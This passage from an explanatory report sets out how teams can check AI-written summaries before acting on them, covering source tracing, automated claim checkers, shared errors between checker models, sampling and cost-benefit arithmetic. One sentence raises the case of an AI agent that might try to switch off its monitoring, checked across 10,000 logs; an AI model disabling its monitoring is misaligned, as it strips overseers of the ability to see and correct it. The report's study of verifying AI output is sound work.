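A reviewer can also make other people less careful. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error and the utility's manager catches 30% of them, so 1.4% get through. The utility then hires a reviewer who also catches 30%. If the manager stops checking because the reviewer has signed the summary, 1.4% still get through. If both keep checking and tend to notice different errors, the figure falls to about 1%.

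## How a safety team can check a summary before acting on it

A reviewer's signature means more when the team has agreed what she must read before signing. The six checks below start with the easiest, which reduce the work for the others. The order and some of the checks are matters of judgment.

| Check | What it guards against | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark what AI wrote | Readers who assume that a person did the work | Judgment, and the Birmingham and Chinese ship cases |
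| 2. List the decision-bearing claims | Time spent on claims that don't matter | Judgment, and a test in which AI checkers did worse on central claims |
| 3. Open the source of each at the exact passage | Fabrication, overgeneralisation, wrong names and numbers | Evidence, since researchers find these errors the same way |
| 4. Trace reports back to their origin | Circular reporting | Probability theory and past cases, but no experiment |
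| 5. Look for omissions | Missing facts that would change the decision | Tests on AI models, and judgment where people do it |
| 6. Have a second person check | Whatever the first person missed | Mixed evidence |

### From the summary to the source

Whoever uses AI for a passage should mark it while writing, because readers can't reliably tell afterwards which passages used AI. The mark should give the model, the date, the question and the documents the model received. Shostack suggests that an analyst's commander might ask "what here came from AI", and these marks make that easy to answer. A label on the whole document is less useful, because "AI-assisted" doesn't show readers which claim in ten pages came from a chatbot.

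To list the decision-bearing claims, the team asks of each claim whether it would act differently if the claim were false. The fictional water utility's digest has 40 claims, but the decision to cut off remote access tonight depends on three:

- attackers got in through version 4
- the utility runs version 4
- cutting off remote access keeps attackers out

Only the first is in the digest. The second is in the utility's own records, and the third is an assumption that nobody wrote down. The advisory gives reason to doubt that assumption, because the attackers stayed at one utility after it cut off remote access. The list therefore has to include what the decision assumes as well as what the summary states.

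A person should check the claims a decision depends on, even if software checks the rest. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six language models as fact-checkers on claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. A checker's average score may therefore overstate its accuracy on the claims a decision depends on.

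For each claim on the list, someone finds the supporting passage and copies it next to the claim. Without this step, a team can have the right document and still miss a conflict. In December 2025, the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees West Midlands Police told Parliament that he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence about Maccabi's fans, though he was still making inquiries. At the same hearing, according to the Home Affairs Committee, he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the police account. Comparing the report with the police account claim by claim would have exposed the conflict.

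A passage can also be on the right subject without supporting the claim. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum links to a textbook page that defines it as an infinite sum.

Some claims can't be checked against a single passage. If an AI safety team reads that an agent "never tried to switch off its monitoring" in 10,000 logs, no single log can confirm it. The team has to search all the logs for attempts instead of relying on a summary of them.

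### Counting sources and finding gaps

The checker finds where each report got the claim and follows it back to someone who saw the event or holds the original record. Each different origin counts as one independent source. The manager's advisory, news article and government bulletin all lead to the same investigators, so they count as one source. If a report doesn't say where it got the claim, it is safer to treat it as a copy, because even a small chance of copying removes much of the value of agreement between reports.

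To find omissions, the checker reads the source and writes down what would matter to the decision before opening the summary. Knowing what kinds of gaps to look for also helps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether AI models notice missing steps in a chain of reasoning. The models found 31% of the omissions with a general instruction and 79% with a list of error types, while the share of false alarms stayed at 20%. An instruction aimed at omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%.

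Suppose models do as well on summaries as they did in the study, and ten of 100 summaries lack something important. With the list of error types, the models find eight of the ten and wrongly flag 18 complete summaries. With the targeted instruction, they find nine and wrongly flag 45, so finding one more omission means 27 more false alarms. A person with a written list of questions, such as how many break-ins the investigators couldn't explain, would probably also do better than one who just looks for "anything missing", but the study doesn't show this.

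When an action is hard to undo, a second person should repeat the checks before anyone acts. The utility's manager could reasonably cut off remote access first and check afterwards, because the utility can restore it in the morning, but nobody can undo the boarding of a foreign ship. The second person should get the sources and the question but not the first person's verdict, because someone who has read "confirmed" has less reason to look hard. Both people also need to know who opens which source. Whoever signs last could answer Shostack's question, "will you stand by the recommendations in this report?"

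### How a support checker works

Software can do part of the third check. A typical support checker works as follows:

1. It splits the summary into claims.
2. For each claim, it finds the relevant passages in the source, or takes the whole source if that is short enough.
3. One or more AI models read the claim with the passages and score how well they support it.
4. The program flags every claim whose score is below a threshold.
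5. A person looks at the flagged claims.

Raising the threshold catches more wrong claims but flags more right ones. Researchers often combine the two rates in one score:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

A checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checker in which two cheap models assess every claim. A third, more expensive model also assesses the claim unless the first two both rate it as supported with high confidence. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it. On a public test of 29,320 claims, the checker reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, matching the best published system. It accepted 82% of the supported claims and caught 77% of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker, but they have released its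 verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score.

Bai and colleagues got similar figures on another test, where GPT-5 and a checker they had trained each scored about 77%. On their own test, in which models had to name the type of error, their checker scored over 90% and GPT-5 scored 49%. They had made that test in much the same way as the checker's training data, so the 77% is a better guide to how the checker would do elsewhere. GPT-5 correctly identified only 17% of the cases in which a summary reversed the relation between two events, and GPT-4o identified 3%.

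Performance also depends on the kind of text. One part of the public test consists of news articles with summaries of several sentences, much like those a security team would read. GauntletScore caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims there, while one of its cheap models working alone caught 21. GauntletScore got 15 claims right that this model got wrong, and eight of these depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. A team that pastes a whole summary into a chatbot and asks whether it is accurate loses this advantage.

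Simple rules can do more harm than good. A rule in GauntletScore that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones.

Some systems also rewrite the claims they reject. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, used two models as a jury and gave them the source article, Wikipedia and web search results. The process took about a minute per summary. On 57 summaries with planted errors, it raised an AI-judged factuality score from 67 to 69 out of 100. It left correct summaries unchanged, along with most of the false ones. Human raters gave the output higher marks for reliability than the uncorrected summaries (4.08 against 3.72 out of 5), which is hard to explain when the system had changed so few of them.

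### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a month's digests contain 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of wrong claims and clears 90% of right ones will flag 16 wrong claims and 98 right ones, and miss four wrong ones. Only 14% of its flags (16 out of 114) mark a real error, because right claims far outnumber wrong ones.

The checker is still useful. A flagged claim is seven times as likely to be wrong as an average one, and the error rate is under 0.5% among the 886 claims the checker clears, compared with 2% among all claims. A flag is a reason to open the source rather than delete the claim automatically, because deleting every flagged claim would remove about six true claims for each false one.

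The table applies the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured to the same 1,000 claims.

| Rates used | Wrong claims caught | Wrong claims missed | Right claims flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| GauntletScore, average of 11 collections | 15 | 5 | 177 | 8% |
| GauntletScore, news summaries | 12 | 8 | 49 | 19% |
| GauntletScore, Wikipedia claims | 19 | 1 | 282 | 6% |

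The same program misses two errors in five on news summaries. It misses almost none on Wikipedia claims, but a reviewer would have to look at about 300 flags to find 19 errors. A team can't tell from a single accuracy figure which of these results it will get, so it has to test the program on its own documents.

The eight AI judges that Leung and colleagues tested rejected at least 86% of claims with even the subtlest planted errors, such as understated figures, and nearly 100% of claims that stated the opposite of the source. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of supported claims, depending on the model. A team checking 980 correct claims would therefore get 179 to 461 false alarms. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. A safety team may do better to pay for a person's time to review the flagged claims than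 to pay for a better judge.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones models make on their own. That could partly explain why Leung and colleagues' judges caught so many, while GauntletScore caught only 58% in news summaries. The tests differ in other ways, though.

A team can also let a checker clear some claims and have people review the rest. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the two cheap models agreed with high confidence on 20% of the claims, and they were right about 98.7% of those. A reviewer could skip that fifth at little risk but would still have to read the other four fifths.

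### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A model may write "attackers are breaking into utilities through version 4" because it treats two cases as a pattern. If the same model then checks the sentence, it may well do so again and find the sentence supported.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that six small models favored their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The odds that it accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. The effect may be weaker for text summaries, because most models can read a passage more easily than an X-ray.

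Using a different model is the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. If two checkers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the wrong claims and their misses have a correlation of *r*, they both miss

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

of the wrong claims. Two checkers that each miss 20% will both miss 4% if their errors are independent, 8% if *r* is 0.26, and 10% if *r* is 0.36. These two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, which compared pairs of models from different families with pairs from the same family. The researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. By one method of reading it, choosing different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. How accurate each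 model was mattered more than which family it came from.

More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged whether pieces of work met a list of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. If overlap means the share of all errors that two models have in common, the errors of two independent judges who are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by 11%. The models were therefore fairly close to independent, assuming similar error rates.

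Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from using two different models. A weaker outside model did no better than the original one.

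A team with only one model can check a claim by asking the model about the claim and its opposite separately, for example "six of the nine utilities had the program" and "six of the nine utilities did not have the program". If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them, and the team can see this without knowing which is true. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The check can't expose a model that consistently accepts the false version and rejects the true one.

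The team can also hide the claim and ask a narrow question, such as "How did the attackers get into the other nine utilities?" When Jin and colleagues instead asked a model to start again from the original question, it repeated its error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79% of cases. They did better by asking about the one visible detail that separated two possible answers, which overturned 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also 12% of the correct ones.

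Upgrading the model that writes the summaries can make the checker less effective. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. Checkers easily rejected weak models' wrong solutions because these often contradicted themselves. Stronger models made mistakes early and then reasoned consistently from them, so the result looked sound. A team that changes its summariser should retest its checker.

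### What a sample can show

A team that can't check every claim may check some at random. If it finds no errors in 150 random claims, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%. The reasoning is that if 2% of all claims were wrong, a sample of 150 would contain no errors only

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 4.8%

of the time. A quick version of the rule is to divide three by the number of claims checked, so 300 clean claims put the limit at 1%.

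This assumes that the person checking notices every error. If she notices only half, the same clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 4%. The claims should also come from many digests. If one digest in ten is full of errors because of a software fault, a team that takes its 150 claims from four digests has a 66% chance of never seeing a bad one. The result applies only to the model, prompt and document type in the sample.

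A low error rate doesn't guarantee that tonight's digest is safe to act on. At an error rate of 2%, a digest of 40 claims still has a 55% chance of containing at least one wrong claim. If exactly one is wrong and the manager checks ten at random, she has only a 25% chance of finding it. With three wrong claims, she has a 59% chance of finding at least one, but she may not find the one that matters. She would do better to spend the same time checking the three claims her decision depends on.

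Sampling estimates how often a summarization process makes errors, so it is mainly useful for deciding whether to keep using a tool or whether a new version is worse. A team can also use the estimated error rate to work out which checks are worth doing.

Published error rates are a poor substitute for checking the summary itself. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, in which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarizing supplied documents. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, although it is one of the models least likely to guess when answering from memory.

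### When a check is worth its cost

Few checks catch every error, so a check is worth doing only if

chance of error × loss if the claim is wrong × share of errors the check catches > cost of the check

Suppose the utility's staff time costs £60 an hour, and that sending out engineers for nothing would cost £4,000.

| Check | Chance of error | Loss | Share caught | Expected saving | Cost | Worth it? |
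|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the advisory for "attackers got in through version 4" | 10% | £4,000 | 80% | £320 | £10 | Yes |
| Open it for "the attacks began in March" | 10% | £50 | 80% | £4 | £10 | No |
| Have a second person spend an hour on all the checks | 2% | £4,000 | 50% | £40 | £60 | No |
| The same, if a wrong decision would cost £50,000 | 2% | £50,000 | 50% | £500 | £60 | Yes |

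The chance of error in the last two rows is lower because the first person has already caught most errors. All these inputs are guesses, but wrong guesses often don't change the answer. The first check is worth its £10 cost as long as the chance of error is above about 0.3%. For the Chinese ship, opening the document behind the claim would have been worthwhile under any sensible estimate of the loss.

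The same arithmetic helps a team decide how many claims a person should check after a support checker has run. If each claim takes five minutes (£5), checking the 114 flagged claims in the earlier example costs £570 and finds 16 errors, or about £36 per error. Checking the 886 cleared claims as well would cost another £4,430 and find the remaining four errors, at about £1,100 each. That makes sense only if an average error costs more than £1,100. Both per-error figures assume that the person catches every error in the claims she checks.

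The rule leaves out the harm from false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects a true warning and the manager leaves remote access on, the loss could be far greater than the price of the check. Where this is a serious risk, the team should subtract it from the expected saving:

chance that the claim is right × chance that the check rejects it anyway × loss from ignoring it

### Recalling a false claim

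Some errors come to light only after people have acted on them. The team then has to find everyone who received the claim, which is possible only if it kept a record. The Home Affairs Committee's report shows how far one idea travelled in Birmingham. West Midlands Police said that Maccabi's fans had targeted Muslims or local people in at least four places:

- **10 October 2025:** a letter to the advisory group
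- **24 October:** the written report to the same group
- **21 November:** a letter to the Committee
- **1 December:** the chief constable's evidence to the Committee, after the Dutch police had contradicted the force's account

The number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam also changed, from 2,000 in the letter of 10 October to 5,000 in the report two weeks later. If the force had kept one entry for this number and updated it for each document, someone would probably have noticed that it had more than doubled.

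A useful record has one entry for each claim that a decision depends on, with the exact passage and version of the source, the name of the person who checked it, and every report or decision that used it. When a source turns out to be wrong, the team looks up the claims that came from it, tells everyone who received them, and asks them to reconsider any decision still in effect. Someone also has to attach the correction to the archived copies, or another model may retrieve the old claim. American analysts reused a fabricator's report on Iraq because nobody had attached the fabrication warning to it. Someone has to correct the data in software too, since a firewall will keep blocking an address until it is removed from the list.

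There is little research on how well such recalls work, so the case for keeping a record rests on judgment and on failures like these. Recording each claim takes a minute or two, which is practical for three claims in a digest but probably not for 40. A recall also can't reach everyone. Nobody could have recalled the Birmingham report from newspaper readers, for example, because it had leaked to the press.

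### What official bodies require

In October 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, according to *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026). The instruction followed concerns about using commercial AI systems in work that depends on accuracy and provenance. That month, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that the police complaints body was investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire for alleged gross misconduct. The officer allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases.

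Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, looked for US state or federal rules on police staff who use unapproved AI tools and found none that applied statewide or nationally. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malware. Individual police departments may still have their own rules.

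In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring a human to review any filing prepared with generative AI and verify its cited authorities, quotations and citations. Hobbs and Hinson, who describe the proposal, also cite a database that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November. The rule would catch invented cases and misquotations, but a filing that left out an unfavourable ruling could still pass because the reviewer would only have to verify what the filing contains.

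The American intelligence standard on open sources includes instructions for documenting the use of AI tools. After CNN published its story about the Chinese ship, the Pentagon defended its "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). But Lillis and Cohen's sources said there was no common standard for checking AI output.

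Song notes that OpenAI has released tools that let one model review another's work inside coding assistants. These tools make a second review easy, but a company still has to decide when staff must use them and who reads the results.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

The strongest practical objection to checking summaries this way is that a full check takes as long as the work the AI was supposed to save, which is often true for a single short document. The water utility's manager can read a three-page advisory in ten minutes, less time than she would need to check ten claims from its summary, so she should read the advisory and ignore the summary.

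For longer material, how much time AI still saves after checking depends on what the team checks. The Pentagon's technology chief described a report that takes 200 hours of staff time to write, or five with AI. Suppose such a report contains 300 claims, and each takes ten minutes to compare with its source. The check takes 50 hours, so the department still saves 145. But this check finds only errors in the report's claims. To find omissions, somebody has to read the underlying papers, which could take up much of those 145 hours.

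Correcting an AI draft can take nearly as long as writing from scratch, as it did for Google's security analysts, but a team may still prefer the corrected draft for its quality.

The objection is therefore largely right about full checking, but much weaker against checking only what a decision depends on. At ten minutes per source, checking three of the digest's 40 claims takes about half an hour, while checking all 40 takes nearly seven hours. The manager could spend another half hour reading the advisory for anything the digest left out. She still wouldn't know what the summaries left out of the documents she didn't open, so she should choose which ones to open based on what she plans to do. If she plans to cut off remote access, she should open the advisory first. If she plans to do nothing, she should open the documents most likely to contain a warning that the digest left out.
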